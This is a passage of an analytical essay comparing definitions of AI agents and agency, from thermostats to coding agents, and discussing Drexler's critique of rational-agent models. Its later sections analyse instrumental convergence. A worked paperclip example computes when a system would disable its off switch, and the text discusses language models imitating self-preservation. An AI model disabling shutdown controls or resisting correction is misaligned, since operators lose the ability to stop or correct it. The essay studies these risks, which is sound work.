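"A specified goal" suggests that somebody specified it, whereas "its goals" could mean that the goals are the system's own. ISO/IEC's definition of an AI system, a few lines below its definition of an agent, refers to "human-defined objectives". The standard's introduction says that terms such as "knowledge" and "decisions" are not meant to anthropomorphize AI systems, and a note adds that "knowledge" does not imply understanding. The entry for "AI agent" has no similar note about "its goals".

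"Autonomy" causes more confusion. In the ISO/IEC standard, an automated system works without human intervention under specified conditions, while an autonomous one can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. NIST applies "autonomous" to the actions of ordinary agent systems. A coding agent that works all night on an assigned bug is therefore autonomous in NIST's usage but only automated in ISO/IEC's. Anyone who applies ISO/IEC's definition to NIST's sentence will conclude that the software sets its own goals.

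An undated explainer, NIST's *What is agentic AI?*, goes further and attributes "independent reasoning" and learning from interactions to agentic systems. The official bodies don't agree about "agentic AI" either. NIST's January request gives it as another name for AI agent systems, while the post on the OECD's site reserves it for more complex systems, generally made up of several coordinated agents. According to the International Telecommunication Union's *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks*, several of the UN agency's own projects use inconsistent terms, and it plans a recommendation on terminology for late 2027.

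### Bent's stricter definition

Bent argues that this variety does real harm. At one prominent AI conference, a paper used "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that made medical decisions, while another used it for reinforcement-learning programs trained on tasks such as hide and seek. Test suites for "agents" may then measure different things, and policymakers may adopt a definition that researchers have abandoned. Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

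1. The system must have an active, measurable effect that meaningfully and persistently alters its environment.
2. It must pursue goals through planning and action over several steps, adapting them to the environment.
3. It must keep and update a representation of the environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Systems that pass can then differ in "agenticness", a word Bent chose to avoid the philosophical weight of "agency". Agenticness has five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Each has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. Bent rates a standard robot vacuum cleaner weakest in learning and places it at the threshold level for interaction and goals. It reaches the intermediate level for coherence and autonomy because it stores maps and returns to its charger.

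A basic thermostat meets the first requirement because it measurably changes the temperature of a room. It fails the other two because it has a fixed target, makes no plans and stores no picture of the room. A smart thermostat is harder to classify. Bent cites a home system that remembers temperature settings and recent preferences as an example of threshold coherence over time. If the system also calculates when to start heating so that the house is warm by seven, it has at least a simple plan.

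Bent says simple chatbots typically fail all three requirements because they only react to input, keep no lasting state and have no meaningful effect on the environment. The last point is debatable, since a chatbot's answer can lead someone to change a medicine or sell a house, and Poole and Mackworth's advising system is an agent even though people carry out its actions. A chatbot that stores notes about its users also has a lasting state. Bent's requirements therefore exclude the simplest chatbots more clearly than chatbots with memory and tools, which Bent acknowledges are a difficult case.

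The coding agent best meets the requirements. It changes files, works through several steps towards a fix, and revises its approach when a test fails. Whether it meets the third requirement depends on what "between interactions" means. The transcript persists from one tool call to the next, but a new session may begin with no record of the previous one.

Bent applies the requirements inconsistently. Static expert systems fail partly because they cannot learn, yet learning is one of the graded dimensions, not a minimum requirement. The vacuum cleaner qualifies even though Bent says it cannot improve through experience. Bent also requires a language model with tools to show goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching". A tester who sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to tell the two apart, so this condition partly loses the advantage of testing from outside.

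The stricter definition would also exclude systems that researchers have good reason to call agents. Russell and Norvig's simple reflex agents have no memory and make no plans, and the same is true of a trained game-playing program that goes straight from each position to a move. Researchers want to compare such programs with ones that plan, and a shared term makes this easier.

Bent considers other arguments for a loose term: that strict boundaries might exclude valuable research, that five dimensions might oversimplify complex systems, and that nobody can impose terminology on a decentralised field. Bent also cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2024 described a grey zone between a model that is prompted once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. Bent replies that the dimensions allow for differences of degree,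 and that researchers can adopt them voluntarily if they prove useful.

That reply weakens the case for the minimum requirements. Bent's most practical recommendation is that authors and test designers state which dimensions they mean and to what degree, which they can do while keeping the broad definition. A paper on medical language models and a paper on hide and seek could both keep using "agent" if each explained what its systems perceive, what they can do and how much they do without supervision.

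## What counts as an agent: thermostats, lamps, calculators and stricter tests

A basic thermostat meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent but not Bent's requirements. Much of that definition's breadth comes from the words "can be viewed as", because one can view almost anything as perceiving and acting.

### A definition that excludes almost nothing

Russell and Norvig say that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent, with the key presses "2 + 2 =" as its percept sequence and the display of "4" as the action it chooses, but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They don't conclude that the calculator is not an agent, and they describe the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In their view, all engineering produces things that interact with the world, and AI deals with the ones that have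 substantial computing resources and difficult decisions to make.

Poole and Mackworth's *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* starts from an even wider definition of an agent, "something that acts in an environment". Its examples include a person, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. A lamp acts by lighting a room, though an ordinary one has little to sense with beyond its switch. A corporation might perceive through sales figures and letters, and act through its employees.

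Franklin and Graesser objected that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. The objection extends beyond programs. A stone wall takes in heat during the day and gives it off at night. If taking in heat counts as perceiving and giving it off counts as acting, the wall is an agent too, and it is hard to think of a physical object that would not be one.

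This breadth makes the definition useless for classification, because everything counts as an agent. The definition still works well for setting up a design problem, such as the automated taxi, where an engineer has already picked the system. Physicists use "system" in much the same way. They can call a bucket of water a system, but the word adds no information about the bucket.

People need a narrower test when they use "agent" to classify things, as a company does when it sells one product as a chatbot and another as an agent.

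### The thermostat's three beliefs

If being an agent depends partly on how someone describes a system, having beliefs might too. John McCarthy, whom Kay credited with the idea of the software agent, argued for something close to this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it was sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, and sometimes necessary in order to express what one knows about its state.

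McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He chose the thermostat as his test case, partly to provoke. A thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

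In a 1983 passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim about a thermostat's beliefs an all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer. But the claim was more modest than it sounds. McCarthy said there was no need to suppose that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. He also thought it unnecessary to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat, since anyone can understand how it works without them.

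Descriptions in mental terms become more useful when something goes wrong. The upstairs of McCarthy's house was once too hot. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Each description gives a plumber a different part to check. The system also didn't "know" that it had failed, and McCarthy used this to specify a better one, which would check whether its actions had worked and report when they hadn't.

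McCarthy preferred to ascribe sets of beliefs that are consistent, change sensibly as new information arrives and lead to behaviour suited to the ascribed goals. Among sets that explain the behaviour equally well, he preferred the one with the fewest beliefs, so he would ascribe none to a stone that never changes or does anything. Complexity doesn't settle whether to ascribe beliefs. He found it hard to ascribe any to a car, which is far more complicated than a thermostat.

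The thermostat probably does not fully meet McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy, though. A guest who believes the room is too cold can be expected to put on a sweater, close a window or complain, while a thermostat said to believe the same can be expected only to switch on the heat. Ascribing the belief to a thermostat therefore conveys only a small part of the information it would convey about a person.

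*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) builds this idea into its definition of an agent. An agent is an entity whose state someone views as made up of mental components, such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. Shoham defines each component precisely, though each corresponds only roughly to its everyday counterpart. Agenthood is therefore "in the mind of the programmer". A thermostat is an agent for an engineer who analyses and controls it in these terms, but not for a colleague who treats it as a switch. Shoham accepts that anything can be described in this way.

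Shoham's definition is more open to the charge of anthropomorphism than Russell and Norvig's, because only Shoham's mentions the mind. But under his definition, whether a machine is an agent depends on the programmer's method, so the definition gives no grounds for concluding that the machine has a mental life.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between Shoham's and Searle's. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. On this view, a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps to predict or explain what it does, and no deeper inner state is necessary. One objection is that goals would then exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett replies that the stance picks out patterns of behaviour that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Dung adopts this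 reply in *Understanding Artificial Agency*.

The thermostat shows what such a pattern could be. One thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, and another a digital sensor and a chip. McCarthy noted that the beliefs he ascribed vary less across all possible thermostats than the mechanisms do. Someone who knows only that a device "wants" the room at 20 degrees can predict that it will turn on the heat if a window blows open, whichever mechanism is inside. Whether that prediction is right doesn't depend on how anyone describes the thermostat. The pattern is real but so simple that an engineer can state all of it in one sentence about temperature. Later researchers have tried to measure such patterns mathematically.

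### "Its own agenda"

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. An autonomous agent, they proposed, is a system that meets these conditions:

- It is situated in an environment and is part of it.
- It senses that environment and acts on it over time.
- It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda".
- Its actions affect what it senses later.

A payroll program reads hours and prints checks, but it fails the test because the checks don't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, while one that monitors a person's typing and corrects errors as the person types might pass. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment. For example, a robot whose only sensor is a camera is not an agent in the dark.

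The calculator also seems to fail Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent not depend on anyone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. A calculator needs a person for both.

A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, as does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that this looks odd and remark that strange things happen at the extremes of a definition. The thermostat qualifies because they allow an agent's "own" agenda to come either from evolved drives, as in animals, or from goals that some other agent designed in. The agenda is the thermostat's own only in the sense that the thermostat carries it out without anyone operating it.

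### Systems that set their own norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) uses a much stricter sense of "own". The three researchers work in a tradition that explains the mind by starting from how living things sustain themselves. They set three conditions for agency, which they regard as individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

**Individuality** requires the system to define itself as distinct from its surroundings. A cell does this by continually producing and repairing its parts, including its membrane. A desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

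**Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be an active source of its interaction with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. They then consider statistical measures of influence. These would have trouble telling a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, since for most of the way down the physics is nearly the same. Their own proposal uses three equations:

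dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. In the third, the system changes some of the conditions, p, during a period T. For example, a diver standing on a cliff is interacting with solid ground, and a few muscle movements replace that condition with free fall. The environment does not typically change the conditions in this way.

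**Normativity** requires the system to regulate its interaction with its environment according to norms that it generates itself. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from a person's own body, but they are not actions because they serve none of that person's norms. The conditions a cell needs to survive set a standard that the cell can fail to meet and that no designer had to supply. A planet has no such standard, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

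On this definition, an agent regulates its interactions with its environment "according to the norms established by its own viability conditions". A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second, because the mother does the warming. Barandiaran and colleagues don't discuss thermostats, but they exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a fixed function. That rules out a thermostat, because its owner chooses the temperature. A thermostat also doesn't build or repair itself, and nothing happens to it if the room stays cold.

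They do not require an agent to be alive. They allow that self-sustaining patterns in a nervous system, or in a robot's habits of movement, could meet the conditions without metabolism.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends more on the observer than the argument about boundaries suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides whether a change counts as altering the conditions of an interaction or as just another part of it. An engineer could describe the thermostat's switch as a condition that the thermostat changes, or as one more variable in the first equation. The thermostat would show asymmetry only under the first description.

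Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) accept this kind of dependence for agency in general. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that it can only be measured relative to a reference frame. This need not make the answer arbitrary, just as a train passenger's speed is a matter of fact once we specify whether we are measuring it relative to the seat or the track.

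Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to large language models. A model fails individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it, since a conversation leaves its parameters unchanged. It fails normativity because it generates no norms or goals of its own. It partly fails asymmetry because a prompt starts the exchange and further prompts steer it. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

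Developers can add memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other models to a language model, and Barandiaran and Almendros treated it as an open question whether the result would even behave like a genuine agent. Language-model agents have become far more capable since then, but their success at tasks doesn't answer the argument, which concerns how a system is organised. The additions are more relevant to it. If a coding agent saves notes and reads them the next day, its activity does affect the agent itself, provided the notes count as part of it. The agent still seems to fail the normativity condition, because an unfixed bug is a problem for the programmer but doesn't make the agent's own software start to break down.

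### Learning from consequences and acting for reasons

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin distinguishes agents from other systems by a particular kind of learning. He starts with criteria from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which require an agent to have learned to produce its outputs selectively in response to inputs. A program that learned a game by reinforcement learning meets these criteria, but so does a spam filter, which doesn't seem to be an agent.

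Butlin argues that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, meaning its value as a step towards something else. A chess program may learn to sacrifice a bishop, despite the immediate loss of material, because this leads to positions it can win. A spam filter learns from examples that people have already labelled. Its training scores each answer separately, and how it labels one message has no effect on which message comes next. Butlin therefore concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals, and that this ordinary "supervised" training does not.

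A thermostat doesn't meet Butlin's condition because it has learned nothing. Whether a language model meets it seems to depend on the model's training. In the first stage, a model predicts the next word of texts that already exist, so its guesses can't change what follows. Many models then go through reinforcement learning. If a coding model learns through this second stage to open a file, which fixes nothing but makes a later fix possible, it seems to meet the condition.

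None of this amounts to intentional action in the philosophers' usual sense, which requires acting for reasons. According to Dung, Butlin thinks some artificial systems meet that standard too, namely reinforcement-learning systems that choose actions using a model of which states follow from which actions and estimates of how good those states are. Suppose a chess program looks ahead and finds that a knight move wins the queen. Given the program's goal, that fact counts in favour of the move. On Butlin's view, the program acts for a reason because it represents that fact and moves the knight as a result.

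Dung replies that this shows only that the program compares the expected value of possible outcomes. When you reach for a cup, your brain may calculate the results of possible movements, but you can't reflect on those calculations or experience them, and they are not *your* reasons for reaching. Dung therefore adds two conditions. The system must have beliefs, meaning structured states that it can combine with one another and with different goals, and can revise in light of evidence. It must also be able to consider its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung argues that these are jointly sufficient for intentional agency, and leaves open whether they are necessary. This account does not require consciousness, which Dung admits is controversial.

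Requiring the ability to reflect would probably set the standard too high. A toddler who drags a chair to the counter to reach the cookies seems to be acting for a reason, but probably cannot yet evaluate it as a reason. A coding agent, by contrast, can produce text that states why its first fix failed and proposes a different one. People disagree about whether such text reports what actually drives the system's choices, as part of a larger dispute about using mental terms for language models.

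Dung rates systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which is his name for acting for reasons. Only goal-directedness is essential. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims, in Dennett's sense, for certain states in many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. Dung says a calculator fails because it has no state that it keeps seeking, while all living things and chess engines pass. ChatGPT scores poorly on autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and a language model without tools lacks efficacy because it only outputs text for people to act on.

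One system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. A thermostat and a chess program can't be ranked this way, because the thermostat changes the physical world without help, while the chess program can plan. On this approach, people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have diminished agency because they score low on efficacy, an uncomfortable consequence that Dung accepts.

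### Four systems compared

The table applies these tests to a simple thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards food, a chess program that was trained by reinforcement learning and looks ahead, and a coding agent whose model was trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Franklin and Graesser count the thermostat and the bacterium as agents, and Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as one. Many of the other entries are open to argument because they apply a test to a case that its authors didn't discuss.

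| Test | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can view it as perceiving and acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone chooses to analyse it in mental terms | Up to them | Up to them | Up to them | Up to them |
| Ascribing beliefs and goals helps to predict it | Slightly | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps returning to or seeking certain states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
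| Pursues its own agenda over time | Yes | Yes | During a game | During a session |
| Maintains itself and sets its own norms | No | Yes | No | No |
| Has learned to act for the sake of later results | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses by using a model of what its actions lead to | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Can reflect on its reasons | No | No | No | Disputed |

The bacterium and the chess program get nearly opposite results on the stricter tests. The bacterium keeps itself alive but inherits most of its responses and, as far as anyone knows, plans nothing. The chess program looks many moves ahead but has nothing at stake, since it runs just as well after a loss. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about which is the better example of an agent, because they differ over whether agency is mainly about having something to lose or about choosing means to an end.

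A second dispute is about where goals come from. Franklin and Graesser accept goals that a designer built in, while Barandiaran and colleagues do not. To the objection that people get many of their norms from parents and society, Barandiaran and colleagues answer that a person internalises such norms, and that success or failure in following them then affects the person, for instance by changing their social identity. On this view, an agent's goal can originate outside it, but the chess program falls short because winning or losing has no bearing on its own continuation. Dung rejects any test that rules out artificial agents from the start, pointing out that, implausibly, even a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human would not count as an agent.

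The tests also need different evidence. An observer can check by watching a system whether it keeps returning to a certain state, but Butlin's condition depends on how the system came to behave as it does. A gigantic lookup table, like the one for the vacuum world, could play the same games as the chess program without having learned anything. It would count as an agent for Russell and Norvig but not for Butlin.

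The right test therefore depends on what one wants to know. An engineer who worries that a coding agent will acquire extra permissions to finish a job should ask whether it has learned to take steps for the sake of later results. The software could do this even though it doesn't maintain itself as a bacterium does. Someone deciding whether to blame the software for any damage would need to know whether it can act for reasons, and its skill at finishing the job wouldn't settle that.

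## The argument that agent models carry over assumptions about human minds

AI researchers were warning one another about applying human terms to programs decades before anyone sold an AI agent. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that the field had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore of crackpottery, and ridiculed several habits that kept it there. According to a summary by the programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted to these habits himself.

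The best remembered of the mistakes McDermott described is the "wishful mnemonic", a name for part of a program, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, that describes what its author hopes the part will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

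The same test works on the two-square vacuum cleaner. If we call it G0034 instead of an agent, it still scores 1,998 points from the same start. Nothing in its three-line program supports the sentence "G0034 would rather stay switched on", and calling it an agent adds no support.

Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that AI is still full of wishful mnemonics, including "neural" networks and machine "learning". IBM claimed on its website that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo, said that AlphaGo did not think it would win one game until towards the end. Silver's remark is easy to restate, because he was presumably describing the probability of winning that AlphaGo estimates from each position. IBM's claim is much harder to connect to a measurement that would support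 it.

Mitchell accepts that scientists may use such phrases as shorthand, but argues that the shorthand can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think. The quotations show how people in the field talked, but not that talking this way changed what any expert expected a system to do.

### Drexler's "mind-shaped slot"

Better names would not satisfy K. Eric Drexler, whose complaint is about the model itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects to the way that studies of very advanced AI treat it as a rational agent, meaning a system that picks the actions with the best expected score. Researchers often adopt this model precisely to avoid talking about human psychology. Drexler thinks it brings some of that psychology back in. The argument has four premises:

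1. Rational-agent models began as idealisations of human decision-making.
2. They remove the content of human minds, such as human values and cognitive limits, but keep the role that a mind plays in guiding decisions. Drexler calls this role a "mind-shaped slot".
3. People who picture AI as filling this slot tend to make further assumptions about it that are true of organisms.
4. Highly capable AI does not need to have the features they assume.

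Drexler concludes that the rational-agent model, though broad, is too narrow to be a general model of intelligent systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned against anthropomorphism by describing human minds as a tiny cluster in the vast space of possible minds. Drexler replies that mind-like systems are themselves a tiny cluster in a larger space of possible intelligent systems.

The third premise covers five assumptions, which Drexler considers common but "far from universal".

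| Assumption about advanced AI | Why it is true of organisms | Drexler's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| It exists as an individual | Each organism is a separate unit | A system of coordinated components |
| It learns from its own experience | An animal learns from what happens to it | Training on data pooled from many sources |
| It develops by modifying itself | Organisms grow, heal and learn | Developers build it and update it |
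| It exists continuously | A dead organism can't start again | Software that starts on demand |
| It pursues goals in the wider world | An organism must act to survive | Software that performs specific tasks |

### How well the premises hold up

The history is broadly right, since economists developed the modern theory of rational choice largely to describe people's decisions. But a concept's origin doesn't settle its content. Engineers based the unit "horsepower" on draught horses, yet rating a motor in horsepower doesn't imply that it resembles a horse. Drexler has to show that the model still retains some feature of human decision-makers.

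The mathematics behind agent models assumes very little about minds. Drexler discusses the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which starts from a few conditions on choices. One is that a system which prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If a system meets all the conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some function that assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler points out that trivial systems meet them, including a device that never does anything and one that values all outcomes equally. Any device that acts only once also meets them, because it takes at least two choices to be inconsistent. These examples count against Drexler's own metaphor of a mind-shaped slot, since even a device that does nothing can fill it.

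The model does keep the assumption that an agent is unified, with one boundary around the system and one standard for scoring everything it does. A group may not fit this assumption, because it can fail to be a rational agent even when every member is one. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. If they decide by majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by two votes to one. No set of numbers can describe the group's choices, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

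Drexler therefore thinks it strange to expect a collection of AI services to merge naturally into one agent that maximises one function. A client can also ask one service to propose a plan and a competing service to criticise it, which makes no sense if they are a single entity. Some collections do behave like one agent, though. If a coordinating program assigns all the work and accepts only results that raise one overall score, the single-agent model may describe the whole system well.

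The definition of an agent implies none of Drexler's five assumptions. The three-line vacuum program learns nothing and never modifies itself. It could stop after 1,000 steps and never run again, and its whole environment is two squares of floor. Its boundary depends on the textbook, since Sutton and Barto would put the motors outside the agent. The third premise is therefore a claim about researchers' habits. Drexler supports it by describing how people discuss advanced AI, without counting how many studies make each assumption or comparing them with studies that use another model. I think researchers plausibly have this habit, but Drexler hasn't shown that the rational-agent model causes it. People might make the same assumptions because animals are the only other intelligent things they know.

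The last premise is the strongest. In 2019, Drexler could already point to programs that translated languages and designed neural networks, and few people thought of these programs as minds. He argued that a coordinated pool of such systems could in principle do theoretical physics or design spacecraft, and that most people would call this high-level general AI.

### Instrumental convergence

Much of the concern about advanced AI rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which sounds like a projection of human ambition. The thesis holds that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help to achieve almost any final goal. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. If the thesis depends on human psychology, Drexler's argument undermines it.

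Suppose a system makes 1,000 paperclips a day and always picks the plan with the highest expected number of paperclips. Its job lasts 30 days, and there is a 10% chance that its operator will permanently switch it off after the first day. It could also spend the first day disabling its off switch, making no paperclips that day. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected total is 1,000 + 0.9 × 29,000 = 27,100 paperclips. If it disables the switch, the expected total is 29,000. It therefore disables the switch, and this result doesn't depend on assuming that the system fears death.

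But small changes reverse the result. On a five-day job, leaving the switch alone yields 1,000 + 0.9 × 4,000 = 4,600 paperclips, while disabling it yields only 4,000. The two plans yield the same number on an 11-day job. If the designer deducts 5,000 points for touching the switch, leaving it alone also scores higher on the 30-day job. A system that can't reach the switch, or whose model of the world doesn't include it, will never plan to disable it. A chess program chooses moves to win but does nothing to protect its power cable, because its only actions are chess moves and its model contains only the board.

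The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the case in a talk posted on his site, Self-Aware Systems (2009). He argued that a sufficiently powerful system would be "strongly motivated" to improve itself, because a more efficient algorithm would raise its performance for the rest of its existence. He added that it would be careful about the changes it made, because one that subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly, by its current standard, for its whole future. "Motivated" is a human word, but the argument passes McDermott's test because it still holds when the word is replaced with "the action with the highest expected score is to improve itself."

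Instrumental convergence requires a system that chooses actions by their predicted effect on a goal, a goal that leaves enough still to gain, and an available action that protects or strengthens the system. None of these conditions requires human psychology. Bostrom says that achieving certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, which is a claim about what would be useful to an agent with a goal.

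Drexler accepts the thesis on those terms but disputes how widely it applies. Bostrom also holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, and Drexler observes that the possible goals must include small ones. A highly intelligent system could have the goal of translating one paragraph, and seizing a data centre would not help it do that.

Mitchell has nearly the opposite objection, that the model leaves out parts of the human mind that intelligence needs. She criticises Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser for being too unlike a person. In her view, nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can exist apart from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thinking. She doubts that a system could be superintelligent and still lack basic common sense about what people want.

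Mitchell's evidence comes from people, and the tight connection between intelligence and emotion in people doesn't show that a machine must have it too. Drexler would probably call that inference anthropomorphic. The system in the paperclip story also doesn't have to misunderstand anyone. It could correctly predict that people would object, but that prediction would change its choice only if their objections affected the number of paperclips.

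### Services instead of agents

Drexler's alternative model, Comprehensive AI Services, treats general intelligence as a property of a collection of services, each performing a limited task. One of these tasks is to develop new services, so the collection can keep gaining abilities. AI could then speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, since some services would design, train and test others. The model still allows agents, as one kind of product among many.

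Scott Alexander, in a 2019 review of the report, illustrates the idea with Google Translate. A superintelligent version might handle multilingual puns and catch subtleties that native speakers miss, but it would still be a translation app and would not try to take over the world, or even to get better at translating. Alexander also compares the human body, which can run, lift and fight, with a car, a crane and a gun, which each do one of these things better.

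Drexler accepts that AI services could be dangerous. Criminals or hostile states could use them, and people could combine them into the kind of agent that worries Bostrom. Drexler also thinks dangerous agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, since evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors.

Drexler returned to the argument in *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026. In the "creature frame", people expect an intelligent system to have its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints. Drexler prefers the "resource frame", in which AI is "a pool of capabilities that can be shaped, composed, and directed".

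The argument for the resource frame is that evolution and training select for different things. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else an animal does. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce errors on a task, and developers keep the designs and methods that produce useful systems. The system's survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler compares this with breeding domestic animals for traits that people want, which often makes them less fit for life in the wild.

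The comparison leads to a different worry, that systems selected to please people may become very good at giving them what they appear to want. Social media algorithms did this when companies optimised them for engagement. Drexler thinks the result could be catastrophic even if no system pursues goals of its own.

Drexler concedes that language models complicate the contrast with evolved creatures. Their training text is full of people pursuing goals, so they learn to model "entities that value continued existence, pursue power and resources". A model can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them, which Drexler calls the "mimicry channel". He maintains that such behaviour differs from a drive because it depends on context and developers can modify it, but the essay cites no experiments measuring how easily they can modify it. Drexler lists other routes to goal-directed behaviour,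 including reinforcement learning and designs that keep a goal active over time.

This is a large concession. In 2019, one could dismiss a prediction that AI would try to preserve itself by saying that AI had not evolved to do so. For a system trained on billions of sentences by and about creatures that try to preserve themselves, the same prediction may be a reasonable inference from the training data. Whether the system has a drive or is imitating one makes little difference if it disables its off switch, but it matters more afterwards, when an engineer has to decide whether to change the training data, the instructions or the whole design.

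### Why people might build agents anyway

Alexander's main doubt about the services model is economic. A service that suggests plans for a person to check and carry out will sometimes be less effective than an agent that acts for itself, which creates pressure to build the agent. Alexander notes that Drexler disagrees, and admits to not understanding why.

Speed is one source of such pressure. A trading firm whose staff approve every order will lose to a firm whose software trades in milliseconds, and a military commander may fear the same disadvantage. Convenience is another, since an owner who wants more customers would often rather assign the whole job than divide it into pieces and inspect each one.

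Alexander also asks whether intelligence can be separated from agency. People act while they think. They decide which book to read next, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to try first, and these choices make them better at thinking. An AI system that directs its own inquiries might likewise outperform one that waits for inputs. Agents may also be easier to train. Developers who want a system that can reason about many subjects might let it practise in simulated worlds, which might produce an agent whether or not they wanted one. Several people pointed Alexander to an essay by the writer Gwern on why tool-like AI is likely to turn into agents. He ended the review without a firm conclusion.

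Drexler answers that people can get the benefits without a single autonomous agent. Large organisations already treat planning, choosing a plan, carrying it out and checking the results as separate functions. AI could strengthen each function while people kept making the decisions, and the systems that act would have limited authority and resources, however intelligent they were. This seems realistic for a bridge or a drug trial, where an extra day of human review adds little to the length of the project, but it is less convincing for the trading firm.

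Drexler also claims that the burden of proof is unequal. He says people in the creature frame must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs to show only one way of building capable systems that avoids this. That is correct if the question is whether safe designs are possible. But critics who worry that someone will build a dangerous agent need to show only that a few developers have a strong enough incentive to do so. A safe design doesn't resolve that worry if those developers ignore it.

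Later developments partly support both sides. Companies build and sell agents, as one would expect from Alexander's argument. His example of separate services no longer fits, because one language model can now translate a letter, write a campaign speech and debug a program. But most of these agents still work on finite tasks that a user assigns, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to Bostrom's.

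### The five assumptions and the agents of 2026

The assumption that an agent is a distinct individual is mostly false of language-model agents, since one model can run in many sessions at once. Drexler also describes systems that start dozens of models on demand for brief tasks. A session with its own transcript and saved notes is closer to an individual, but a user can copy the transcript and continue each copy separately. It would then be of little use to ask which copy is the original agent, as it would be with copies of a document.

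A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent learns from its own experience only through its transcript and any notes it saves. Most of what the model can do comes from training on text pooled from many sources and on practice tasks, where developers combine the results of many parallel attempts into one update. In another arrangement, which Drexler calls fleet learning, many deployed copies share updates based on what all of them have encountered.

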